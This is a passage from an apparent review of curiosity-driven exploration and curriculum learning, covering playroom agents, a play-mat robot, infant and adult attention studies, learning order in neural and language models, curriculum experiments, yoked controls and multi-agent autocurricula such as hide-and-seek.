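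With one object in the room, training went through two stages. At first the agent mostly moved around, as if choosing actions at random, and the loss fell as the world model learned how the agent's movements change the view. Then the agent began to seek out the object, and the loss rose. By the end, the object was in play in 61.1 percent of frames, compared with 0.40 percent for an agent that acted at random.

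The agent learned about its own motion first because a randomly moving agent is rarely close to an object and facing it, so nearly all its early experience is of its own movement. The world model of the agent that kept acting at random learned to predict this movement just as well. Curiosity therefore explains why the agent later turned to the object, but not why it learned about its own motion first.

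The order also differs from the gridworld's, where the window went to walls before it went to the agent. In the playroom, walls never became a target, presumably because the main world model is scored on inferring actions and not on predicting scenery.

### Why the loss rises when a new stage begins

The training loss is an average over whatever the agent is currently doing, so it depends on the mix of experience as well as on the world model's skill. It can therefore rise even if the model has not become worse.

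Suppose the loss is 0.1 for frames that contain only the agent's own motion and 0.5 for frames with an object in play. If objects are in play in 0.4 percent of frames, the average loss is 0.10. If they are in play in 61 percent of frames, it is 0.34. Practice might then lower the loss on object frames to 0.4, which brings the average down to 0.28. The world model would then be better at predicting objects and no worse at predicting the agent's own motion, but its training loss would be almost three times the initial 0.10.

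To measure skill separately, Haber and colleagues tested every world model on the same examples, collected with random actions. They also froze the image-processing part of some world models at its random starting values. They then checked whether a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned to tell the 16 shapes apart, which the networks had not been trained to do. Guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time.

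| World model | Choice of actions | Frames with object in play | Forces inferred correctly | Shapes recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the action | Error-seeking | 61.1% | 51.1% | 28.5% |
| Infers the action | Random | 0.40% | 42.1% | 12.3% |
| Infers the action, frozen vision | Error-seeking | 47.9% | 33.1% | 22.0% |
| Infers the action, frozen vision | Random | 0.50% | 20.8% | 13.0% |
| Predicts the next compressed image | Error-seeking | 12.8% | 45.1% | 18.7% |

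The error-seeking agent's play improved its world model, which inferred 51.1 percent of forces correctly, compared with 42.1 percent for the random agent's model. It also kept what it had learned in the first stage. On examples without an object in play, it inferred the forward speed correctly 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 96.0 percent for the random agent's model.

Surprisingly, an agent with frozen vision, whose world model could not learn to process images any better, still had an object in play almost half the time. The agent evidently turns to objects as long as they keep producing more error than moving around does, even if its world model makes little progress with them.

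Some of the play may be noise fixation. Haber and colleagues give the example of an agent that presses an object straight into the floor. The object doesn't move however hard the agent pushes, so no world model could infer the force.

### What the designers of the playroom supplied

In the one-object experiments, the self-model predicted only whether the loss would be above a threshold, not its exact value. Haber and colleagues tuned this threshold, which was 0.28 for the main world model, to get the agent to attend to objects. Between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps into training, the threshold had to lie above almost all losses from the agent's own motion and below almost all losses from playing with an object. They did not program an interest in objects directly, but they chose a threshold that favored it.

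In rooms with two objects, some agents reached a third stage, in which the loss rose again and the agent gathered the objects so that it could interact with both at once. Agents with the main world model reached this stage when the self-model looked 40 steps ahead, but not when it looked five steps ahead. Agents with the second world model did not reach it even with a longer horizon. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a shorter paper by the same group, reports that an agent looking 20 steps ahead learned to play with one object but not with two. An agent probably has to spend many steps gathering objects before it encounters larger errors, so one with a short horizon has little reason to begin.

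The self-model in these experiments also had two higher thresholds. With only the lowest threshold, playing with two objects would have earned about the same reward as playing with one. The third stage therefore depended on the horizon, the thresholds and the choice of world model, none of which is a property of the objects.

The first two stages were more robust. When Haber and colleagues halved the room's width and length and the agent's top speed, the same stages appeared about four times sooner. This fits the idea that a stage's timing depends partly on how easy its target is to find, as in the toy model of the gridworld.

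### A robot on a play mat

In 2007 Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner reported the Playground Experiment, which rewarded a real robot for learning progress. They put a Sony AIBO, a dog-shaped robot, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite, or swing a leg. Two numbers specified the head turn, one set the depth of the crouch, and two set the angle and strength of the leg swing.

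After each action, the robot received three yes-or-no readings, which it learned to predict: whether it saw a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. As experience accumulated, the program divided the possible actions into regions and tracked how quickly the prediction error was falling in each. It usually chose an action from the region where the error was falling fastest, and sometimes chose one at random.

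In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the robot began with random actions and then concentrated on one thing after another:

1. It only looked around.
2. It bit in all directions, whether or not a toy was there.
3. It swung its leg without looking at a toy.
4. It moved its head around one of the toys, which went in and out of view.
5. It bit the toy it could bite.
6. It hit the toy it could hit.

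Looking became a focus first, then biting, then hitting, because looking requires two numbers, biting three and hitting four.

Because each run with the real robot lasted several hours, the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from the recordings and ran the experiment in it 200 times. Only 34 percent of the runs showed the full pattern, in which the robot first looked around and then went from aimless to aimed actions for both biting and hitting. Biting came before hitting in a large majority of runs, but in some hitting came first. The robot went through a period of regularly biting one toy in every run, and a period of regularly hitting the other in 78 percent of runs.

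If the gridworld's timeline varies as much as the robot's did, the general progression from static to moving objects could be reliable even though the exact sequence is not.

The robot had a good deal of help from its designers, who supplied detectors for the relevant events and ready-made movements for biting and hitting. They also waited for the toys to stop moving before allowing the next action, so its outcome never depended on earlier ones. By deciding how many numbers each movement required, they indirectly made some movements harder to learn than others.

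### Tasks that build on one another

Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues (2019), in *Control What You Can*, describe an agent that chooses between whole tasks. It moves around a walled arena with four objects: a tool it can pick up, a heavy object that moves only with the help of the tool, an unreliable object that fails to respond in half of all attempts, and an object that wanders at random whatever the agent does. The agent has five tasks, which are to bring itself or any one of the objects to a given location. Its reward for choosing a task combines progress with surprise:

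reward = |change in success rate| + β × surprise

Here surprise is 1 if the world model's error goes well outside its usual range during the attempt, and 0 otherwise. The factor β is small, so surprise matters mainly when there is no progress.

At the start, the agent has never moved the tool, so its success rate and progress are both zero. If it bumps into the tool by accident, the tool moves, the world model's prediction fails, and the agent receives a small reward. The agent also learns from such events that reaching the tool is a useful first step. When Blaes and colleagues removed the surprise signal from all parts of the system, the agent learned only to move itself.

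The complete agent first spread its attempts evenly, then concentrated on moving itself, next on the tool and the unreliable object, and after about 3.5 million steps on the heavy object. The arena determines much of this order. An agent cannot pick up the tool without first reaching it, or shift the heavy object without the tool, so any agent that learns all three tasks must learn them in that order. Using progress and surprise to choose tasks mainly affected how soon the agent learned them. An agent that chose tasks evenly throughout took longer to master the hard ones.

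Once the success rates had leveled off, the unreliable object received the most attention. Its success rate kept going up and down by chance, and because the formula ignores the sign of a change, every swing counted as progress. Ignoring the sign draws an agent back to tasks it has forgotten, and Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi recommend it for models of curiosity in general in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (2024). Blaes and colleagues' experiment shows the drawback, a mild form of noise fixation.

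This agent also had a lot of built-in structure. It received the exact positions of everything in the arena, already grouped by object, and had a separate policy for each task. But it had no initial information about which objects it could control or which tasks depended on others.

### What keeps infants looking

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) found in *The Goldilocks Effect* that infants do not look longest at whatever they can predict least, whereas an error-seeking agent would.

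In the first of two experiments, 42 infants aged seven to eight months watched a screen that rose and fell in front of a toy. After the first time, the toy was there with a probability that differed from one sequence to the next, from never to always. Each sequence ended when the infant looked away for a second. Kidd and colleagues calculated the surprise of each event with a simple statistical model that counts what has happened so far:

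probability of an event = (times seen so far + 1) / (all events so far + 2)

surprise = −log₂ (probability)

Suppose the toy has appeared ten times in a row. The probability that it will appear again is 11/12, so the surprise is 0.13 bits if it does and 3.58 bits if it doesn't. Infants were least likely to look away at events with a surprise of about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 42 percent, and more likely to look away at events near either extreme.

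The effect in this experiment was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It was much larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes. Kidd and colleagues conclude that infants avoid both what they already know and what would take too much effort to learn.

A preference for medium surprise could still have several causes. Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) tried to separate surprise from learning in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*. According to the Donders Institute's *How Infants are master learners*, eight-month-olds watched shapes that each moved to a corner of a screen. In each sequence, the shape went to one corner more often than the others. The infants kept watching as long as there was still a lot to learn about where the shape would go, and this mattered much more than how surprising or predictable its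 movements were.

*Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* gives a formula for what an infant could learn from one event in a task with four possible locations. It compares the probabilities before and after the event:

information gained = Σ new probability × log₂ (new probability / old probability)

At the start, each corner has a probability of 25 percent, so the surprise is 2 bits wherever the shape goes. The first movement raises one corner to 40 percent and lowers the others to 20 percent, an information gain of 0.078 bits. Now suppose ten movements have gone to the four corners 8, 1, 1 and 0 times, and the next goes to the last corner. The surprise is 3.8 bits, but the gain is only 0.034 bits, because one exception barely changes probabilities based on ten earlier movements. An error-seeking agent would therefore prefer the exception to the first movement,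 while an agent rewarded for information gain would prefer the first movement.

Poli and colleagues found that surprise, along with predictability and learning progress, still helped to explain how quickly infants looked at the shape, how long they looked and when they stopped. But infants who followed surprise alone would risk noise fixation. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives the example of a child absorbed in the pattern of raindrops.

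### Adults who choose what to practice

Adults can get stuck in this way too. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 adults played an online game in which they guessed what four families of cartoon monsters like to eat. In the easiest family, only one visible feature varied, and it determined the food. In the second, an irrelevant feature varied as well. In the third, the food depended on two features together, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants chose freely among the families for 250 rounds.

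| Family | Told to learn as much as possible | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One relevant, one irrelevant feature | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The participants told to learn as much as possible expected a test, and they spent more time on the random family than on any other. They also learned somewhat more overall than the other group. They could not have known in advance that one family was random, so it was reasonable to spend some time on it, but not to choose it most often.

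Ten and colleagues then modeled each person's choices with a score for each family:

score = a × recent success rate + b × recent change in success rate

People with a negative *a* prefer families that produce many errors, much as an error-seeking agent would, and people with a positive *b* prefer families where their performance is improving. The model with both terms explained the choices best for 71 percent of the people with the instruction and 74 percent of those without it, so most people seem to use both kinds of information.

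From about round 80, people whose choices depended mainly on errors turned increasingly to the random family before mastering the hardest learnable one, while people whose choices depended mainly on progress did not. Of the error-driven group, 35 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64 percent of the progress-driven group. Nobody assigned people to these strategies, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

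Poli, Meyer and colleagues also found, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, that people stayed longer with a source of information while they were learning faster from it. When they moved on, both the progress they expected and the novelty of the alternatives influenced where they went. It is less clear how the brain would calculate progress. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that several quite different calculations would fit the learning-progress theory.

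### How far the comparison goes

Infants, adults and curious agents share a feedback loop in which what they have already learned affects what they attend to next, but their rewards differ. Sahni and Isbell's agent and the one in the playroom both seek the largest errors, while infants tend to look away from very surprising events. An infant's attention is closer to that of the robot on the play mat, which was rewarded for progress.

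Few studies directly compare people's gaze with a simulated observer's. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Modeling the Developmental Variability of Human Attention*, showed 12 people small spherical robots that stayed still, moved back and forth, moved randomly or imitated living things. The participants looked most at the lifelike robots, as did the simulated observer with a progress reward, and the order of looking times across the kinds of movement was similar for both. This small pilot compared total looking time, so it does not show whether people's interest rose and fell in the same stages as the simulated observer's.

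Timescale is a larger problem. The infant experiments show what holds attention during a sequence of at most a minute, but the stages of infancy unfold over months, and nobody has shown that falling prediction errors produce them.

Growth also changes what an infant can see, regardless of what the infant finds interesting. In 2018 Linda Smith and colleagues reviewed recordings from small cameras worn on infants' heads. In the first months, when babies cannot move around and adults lean over them, much of what they see is close-up faces. Later, as they sit up, reach and handle things, they see more hands and objects. A crawling infant sees mostly floor, but sees more of the room when standing.

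Eyesight could have a similar effect. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* cites earlier studies which found that the upper limit on the complexity infants prefer rises with age, much like a curriculum driven by curiosity. In its own experiment, the number of edges in a picture affected how long older infants looked, but not younger infants or toddlers. One explanation it offers is that the younger infants could not see some of the edges. Experience probably plays a part too, since *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports that shift.

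The agent's camera, strength and speed stayed the same throughout its training in the playroom, so physical growth cannot explain its stages of attention. If an infant also attends first to its own movements, then to single objects and later to combinations of objects, the similarity is only weak evidence for a common cause, because the infant's maturing body could produce the same order.

Researchers can remove a robot's curiosity without changing its body. *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* compares robots without curiosity to robots that are curious about sight, touch and their own posture, and to others that are also curious about a voice giving feedback. The robots train on 60 of 180 possible commands, and the researchers track their success with the remaining commands separately for each kind of action. The nearest equivalent with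 infants would be to compare children of the same age, some of whom can already sit or crawl and some of whom can't, and test whether their attention changes with age, posture or what they have learned.

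## Learning order without chosen data, and whether order helps

If an agent learns things in order, that does not prove its attention produced the order. Even the playroom agent that acted at random learned to predict its own movement. Networks with no influence over their training data also consistently learn some things before others, an order known as an implicit curriculum. In the gridworld, the memory might have learned walls before enemies even if the window had moved at random. Sahni and Isbell conjecture that the order helped the memory, which is a separate question.

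### Stronger patterns first

One simple kind of network learns in an order that can be calculated exactly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyzes a network that learns facts about living things. Given an item, such as a canary, the network predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. Each pass through the data presents the items in random order, so nobody arranges them from easy to hard.

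The network is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. It has two layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, and its prediction is the second layer times the first layer times the item. In one example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Only the animals can move, and each item also has a property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

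Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical technique, splits such data into patterns that each link a group of items to a group of properties. One pattern separates animals from plants, and another separates the canary from the salmon. Each pattern has a strength, s, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data. The animal-plant pattern is the stronger of these two.

Let a be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned. It grows at the rate

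rate of a = 2a(s − a) / τ

where τ sets the pace of training. If a starts at a small value a₀, then after time t it has reached

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Growth is slow at first because a is itself a factor in the rate. Neither layer can improve a pattern much until the other layer has begun to represent it. Then growth accelerates, and it levels off as a approaches s. If a starts at a small value ε, it comes within ε of s after roughly

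t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes 1.50 units of time and a pattern of strength 1 takes 4.61. The first formula gives the share of each pattern that the network has learned along the way:

| Time | Strong pattern (s = 4) | Weak pattern (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 7% |
| 1.5 | over 99% | 17% |
| 3.0 | over 99% | 80% |
| 4.6 | over 99% | 99% |

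This network learns in two visible stages, although the data stay the same. A one-layer network would not have these stages. Its learning time is τ × ln(s/ε), or 5.99 for the strong pattern and 4.61 for the weak one, and at time 1.5 it has learned 78 percent of each. The order therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already found that deep linear networks improve rapidly after long plateaus.

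The same mathematics explains why some errors temporarily grow. Partway through training, the network predicts that the salmon can fly. One of the two animals in its training data flies, and it has learned to tell animals from plants but not yet the canary from the salmon. Its error on this fact rises and then falls, while its total error keeps falling. In the gridworld, forgetting is still the more likely reason that the errors for walls and the goal rose for a while, but a temporary rise alone does not show that a change of attention caused it.

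The formulas assume small starting weights, slow learning and items that are unrelated as inputs. The gridworld's memory is much more complicated. Even so, a long, fixed wall is probably a strong pattern in this sense and an enemy's path a weak one, so a memory trained on random glimpses might well learn the wall before the path.

### The order in which language models acquire skills

Language models do not choose the text they learn from. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether different models still acquire skills in the same order. They wrote 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composite tasks that chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

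The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Their developers had published versions saved during training, and Liu and colleagues tested roughly one version for every 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. In the main analysis, they counted a task as acquired at the first version that answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly.

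They then compared the orders for each pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the 45 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early in every model. Changing letter case came next, followed by word endings and then translation. Harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last. The order was similar even for models trained on different mixtures of text, including one with a large share of program code. Liu and colleagues also cite Mishra and colleagues, who found that language models learn mathematical skills in roughly the order schools teach them, even though the training data are in random order.

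The agreement depends on how one defines acquiring a skill. When Liu and colleagues instead used the point at which a model reached 80 percent of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.08. They argue that this definition is misleading for weak models, because a model whose best score on a task is 10 percent would count as having acquired it at 8 percent.

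That is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold, but a fixed threshold also mixes when a model improves with how good it eventually becomes. Tasks that a model never acquires all tie for last in its order, so two models can agree partly because they fail at the same tasks. The gridworld has a similar ambiguity. Error on walls could be the first to halve but, because it starts so high, not the first to fall below a fixed threshold.

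Composite tasks usually followed their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task came no earlier than the tasks it combines. It came before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three, and those three all involved picking out a first letter. The expected order failed in 29 percent of cases. The true figure could be higher, because if a composite task and its parts first appeared in the same saved version, that counted as the right order.

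### Twenty-five thousand networks

If networks tend to learn examples in a consistent order, a designer could present the examples in that order from the start. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained over 25,000 networks to classify images and found that this rarely helps.

They began with the implicit curriculum, the order in which a network learns examples from shuffled data. They trained 142 combinations of network design and training method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they recorded the earliest pass through the data from which the network classified it correctly every time. Networks of similar design learned the images in a similar order. The orders were much more alike among convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across an image, than between convolutional networks and those that connect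 every pixel to every unit.

Next, Wu and colleagues gave each image a difficulty score, based on how reliably networks that had not trained on the image classified it correctly. Training started with part of the collection and added the remaining images according to one of 180 schedules. Some schedules started with 80 percent of the images and others with as little as 0.25 percent. They ran every schedule with the easiest images first, with the hardest first and in random order. The random order is a control, because the training set grows in the same way but the order doesn't depend on difficulty.

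Many schedules beat the average result of ordinary training, in which the network sees the whole shuffled collection from the start. But the best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues also trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three, and compared the schedules with the best group average. No schedule, in any order, did significantly better. On CIFAR-10, the highest average accuracy came from a random order.

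Showing a network the hardest images first made it learn hard images sooner, while starting with the easiest left the usual order roughly unchanged. A designer can therefore change the order in which a network learns and still reach about the same accuracy.

Order mattered more when training was short. With 17,600 training steps, ordinary training did as well as any curriculum. With 1,760 steps, starting with easy images gave higher accuracy, and with 352 steps the advantage was larger. But in the shortest runs the random schedules also beat ordinary training, so some of the gain came from concentrating on fewer images, whether or not they were easy.

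Starting with easy images also helped when some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20 and 80 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and easy-first training did best by a large margin at every level. A mislabeled image is hard to match to its wrong label, so it gets a high difficulty score and comes late. With 20 and 60 percent of the labels scrambled, the best schedules never reached the mislabeled images, so these gains came mainly from leaving out bad data. Larger collections of food photographs gave the same overall pattern, with no gain in ordinary training but a gain when training was short or labels were unreliable.

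Wu and colleagues calculated the difficulty scores before training, so their schedules could not respond to the mistakes a particular network was making. The glimpse agent's choices did respond to the memory's current errors, so the negative result does not rule out a benefit in the gridworld. The result does suggest looking for one early in training. The memory receives only one small patch per time step, so at that stage it is short of data, much like a network with few training steps. An advantage at iteration 20,000 could have mostly disappeared by iteration 200,000.

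### Why an early lead can disappear

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, worked out mathematically when order should matter. In their model, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the yes-or-no answers of a fixed "teacher" network. In most of their analysis, only half of the inputs affect the teacher's answer. The other half are zero in easy examples. In hard examples they vary as much as the relevant inputs, so the student has to learn which inputs to ignore.

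When the student saw each example only once, an easy-first order made it learn faster. Its final accuracy was only slightly better, and only with well-chosen training settings. If the student started with large random weights, for example, it did best with the hard examples first. This sensitivity may be one reason earlier studies disagreed about which order is best.

When the student could go over the examples repeatedly until it stopped improving, order made no difference. The error in this model has a single lowest point for any set of examples, and training always ends there. A student that trains first on easy examples and then on hard ones therefore ends at the lowest point for the hard examples, regardless of what it learned from the easy ones.

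To preserve the first stage, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from it:

second-stage loss = error on the new examples + (γ/2) × ‖new weights − first-stage weights‖²

Training also included a standard penalty on large weights. γ controls how strongly the student retains what it learned first. With a suitable γ, training from easy to hard improved final accuracy, especially when most inputs were irrelevant.

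In people, the benefit of starting with easy cases also depends on how much of the detail is irrelevant. Saglietti and colleagues cite experiments by Pashler and Mozer, who taught volunteers to sort stimuli such as cartoon demons with horns of different lengths. Starting with easy cases helped considerably when three quarters of the features were irrelevant, but not when none were. Toddlers may create easy cases for themselves by picking up an object and holding it in the middle of their view, which leaves less clutter in sight.

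If the gridworld's memory behaved like this student, its early stages would have had little lasting effect, because nothing in the training held the networks close to their earlier weights. But the memory is a deep network whose error can have many minima, so its weights at the start of a stage can affect which minimum it reaches. The theory therefore gives a reason to doubt a lasting benefit but doesn't rule one out.

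### Ordering and selecting data in 2026

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with a reasoning model in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles get harder as the number of people increases. The model judged its own answers, and training then made it more likely to give the answers it had judged correct.

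Before this training, the model solved 31.0 percent of a test set with two to eight people per puzzle. Training first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five raised this to 44.8 percent, while training on a mixture of the same sizes raised it to 41.2 percent. When the researchers supplied the correct judgments, the easy-to-hard order also did better, reaching 53.3 percent compared with 48.8 percent for the mixture.

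The comparison is biased toward the curriculum, which had two rounds of training while the mixture apparently had one. In the second round, the model produced and judged new answers after it had already improved. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on the easy puzzles alone, which gave 40.7 percent after one round and 43.3 after two. Using harder puzzles in the second round instead added only another 1.5 points, less than the standard deviation of about 2 points between repeated tests. Giving the mixture a second round would make the comparison fairer.

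In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) found a much larger effect of order when training networks on arithmetic with remainders after division by 9,973. Every network saw the same examples equally often, and only their order differed. The training set covered 0.3 percent of the possible problems. A network whose examples were reshuffled for every pass reached 0.30 percent accuracy on new problems after 5,000 passes. Networks trained with either of two fixed orders reached 99.5 percent within 659 passes.

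One of those two orders was random, with no progression from easy to hard, so its advantage came from repeating the same sequence. A third fixed order, designed to be harmful, prevented learning altogether. LeDoux's explanation is that each training step changes what the next one does, and these interactions can add up under a fixed order but mostly cancel out under constant reshuffling. The result shows that order can matter, but it is unclear how far it carries over to images or moving enemies, because arithmetic with remainders has an unusually regular structure.

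Other researchers concentrate on which data to use. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, select text by its epiplexity, a measure of how much learnable structure it contains. Finzi and colleagues, who introduced the measure, define it as the size of the model that allows the shortest total description of the data and the model together, within a fixed computing budget. In practice, one can estimate it from the errors during training:

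epiplexity ≈ Σ (error when the model first saw an example − final model's error on that example)

Suppose a model trains on four batches of text, and we sum how much its error on each batch exceeds the final model's error on that batch. On a repeated phrase, the errors are 4, 0, 0 and 0 and the final model's error is 0, so the sum is 4. On random letters, the error stays at 4, so the sum is 0. On an informative text, the errors are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the final model's error is 1 on every batch, so the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. This measure is related to learning progress and also does not reward noise.

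Su and colleagues used the estimate during training to decide how much text to draw from each of 30 sources. They compared their method with ADO, an earlier selection method, and with sampling in proportion to each source's size. The figures are average accuracies on ten language tasks, over three training runs:

| Model size | Epiplexity | ADO | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 39.5% | 39.4% | 38.7% |
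| 1.3 billion parameters | 43.3% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

The gain over ADO is negligible for the smaller model and modest for the larger one. On the Pile, an older collection of text, a model trained only on the largest source did better than one trained with ADO, which adjusts the mixture of sources during training.

Selecting text by epiplexity changes both how much text comes from each source and when it comes. Comparing the results with those from unselected text therefore doesn't show which change is responsible for any difference. To find out, someone would have to train a new model on the same selected text in shuffled order.

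### Separating choice from order

The same idea works for any learner that chooses its own data. One records everything the first learner trained on and gives it to others, either unchanged or shuffled. Psychologists call the unchanged version a yoked control. Each comparison then isolates one possible source of benefit:

| Comparison | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| First learner and a second that receives its data unchanged | Whether it helps to choose data that suit one's own errors |
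| Data unchanged and the same data shuffled | Whether the order helps |
| Shuffled data and data selected at random | Whether the chosen examples are more useful |

The playroom's comparison between curious and random agents changed all three things at once.

In a 1963 yoked experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran an equivalent experiment with programs that play video games. Two agents had the same design but different random starting weights. The active agent played and learned in the usual way. The passive agent trained on the same batches of experience in the same order but had no influence on the play.

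Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from its partner's curriculum, even though the same data were good enough for the partner. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of situations on average.

Ostrovski and colleagues trace most of the problem to actions that the active agent rarely tried. The recordings contain little evidence about these actions, so the passive agent can greatly overestimate their value. An active agent that makes the same mistake will try the action, get a poor result and correct its estimate. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Letting it generate 10 to 20 percent of its training data itself helped substantially, and when it generated half, the gap between the two agents disappeared.

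In a second version, the researchers froze a trained agent's policy and used it to generate the data. The passive agent started as an exact copy of the trained agent, yet its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. Different starting weights therefore cannot fully explain why passive agents perform poorly.

These results concern agents that have to act, and they may not apply to a world model. When the copy was trained only to estimate how much reward the frozen policy would collect, it predicted accurately for actions that were common in its data. It failed when it had to choose actions using those estimates, because its estimates for rare actions were wrong. The gridworld's memory only makes predictions, so it could probably learn more from another agent's glimpses than these game players learned from another agent's play. It might still predict badly in places the recorded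 window rarely covered.

The complete set of controls would be fairly easy to run in the gridworld, since the episodes are already recorded. One would save every window position from a training run and train three new memories. The first would train on the glimpses from that run in their original order. The second would train on the same glimpses with the episodes shuffled across the whole of training, but with the order within each episode preserved so that the memory could still learn about movement. The third would train on random glimpses. All three would then be tested on the same test, with the same policy placing the window. If the first two did equally well and both did better than the third, the benefit would come from which patches the window selected, and the progression from walls to enemies would be a by-product.

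## Curricula created by opponents and by models that set tasks

The enemies in Sahni and Isbell's gridworld move by the same rules throughout training, so once the memory has learned those rules, the recordings contain nothing more to learn. If the enemies also learned, and began to dodge behind walls when the agent came near, the memory's predictions would fail again and the window would have a new stage to go through.

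Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, make the same point with a board game. Suppose someone plays alone on a 19-by-19 board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia. The board is the same, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from the opponent.

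### Autocurricula

Leibo and colleagues introduced the term autocurriculum for a sequence of new challenges created by learners adapting to one another. They use "challenge" to mean a change in how well a learner's current policy does compared with other policies. When one player finds a better strategy, the opponent's best reply changes. Once the opponent learns that reply, the first player's strategy may stop working. Neither player needs a curiosity reward, because a player that only tries to win still has to change when its old methods fail.

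The gridworld comes close to this definition. The glimpse agent and the memory adapt to each other, since the agent is rewarded for errors that the memory learns to remove. But the agent can only select from recorded scenes, so it cannot make an enemy move in a new way.

Even an opponent that adapts may not provide new challenges for long. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player mostly chooses rock, the other learns to choose paper, the first switches to scissors, and the second then switches to rock. Both players keep adapting, but they face the same three challenges repeatedly. Forgetting can cause similar loops in more complex games, because a player that forgets how to beat an old strategy gives its opponent a reason to use it again. Designers therefore usually train a player against a varied set of its own older versions as well as the latest one.

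If the rock-paper-scissors players do reach equilibrium, each will choose all three moves at random and equally often. Each move would then contain 1.58 bits of noise that no world model could predict, so an error-seeking agent could get stuck watching a skilled opponent, much as it does with a television.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known autocurriculum in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that the other team cannot move it. Each episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers cannot move and nobody gets a reward, so the hiders have time to prepare. After that, the hiders get a reward of 1 at every step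 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite, and neither team is rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

| Stage | Episodes before it appeared | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From early on | Seekers chased and hiders ran away |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders moved boxes together or against walls and locked them |
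| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers used ramps to get over the walls of the forts |
| Ramp defense | About 110 million | Hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode it to the fort |
| Surf defense | After box surfing | Hiders locked all the boxes before building |

The counts are rough. In a separate measurement of training speed, the standard version took 132 million episodes to reach ramp defense.

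Much of the order in which the teams learn these strategies follows from the game. Seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a fort to enter, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps away until seekers use them. These dependencies arose because one team's solution created the other team's next problem, whereas in the arena with a tool and a heavy object, the designers built similar dependencies in.

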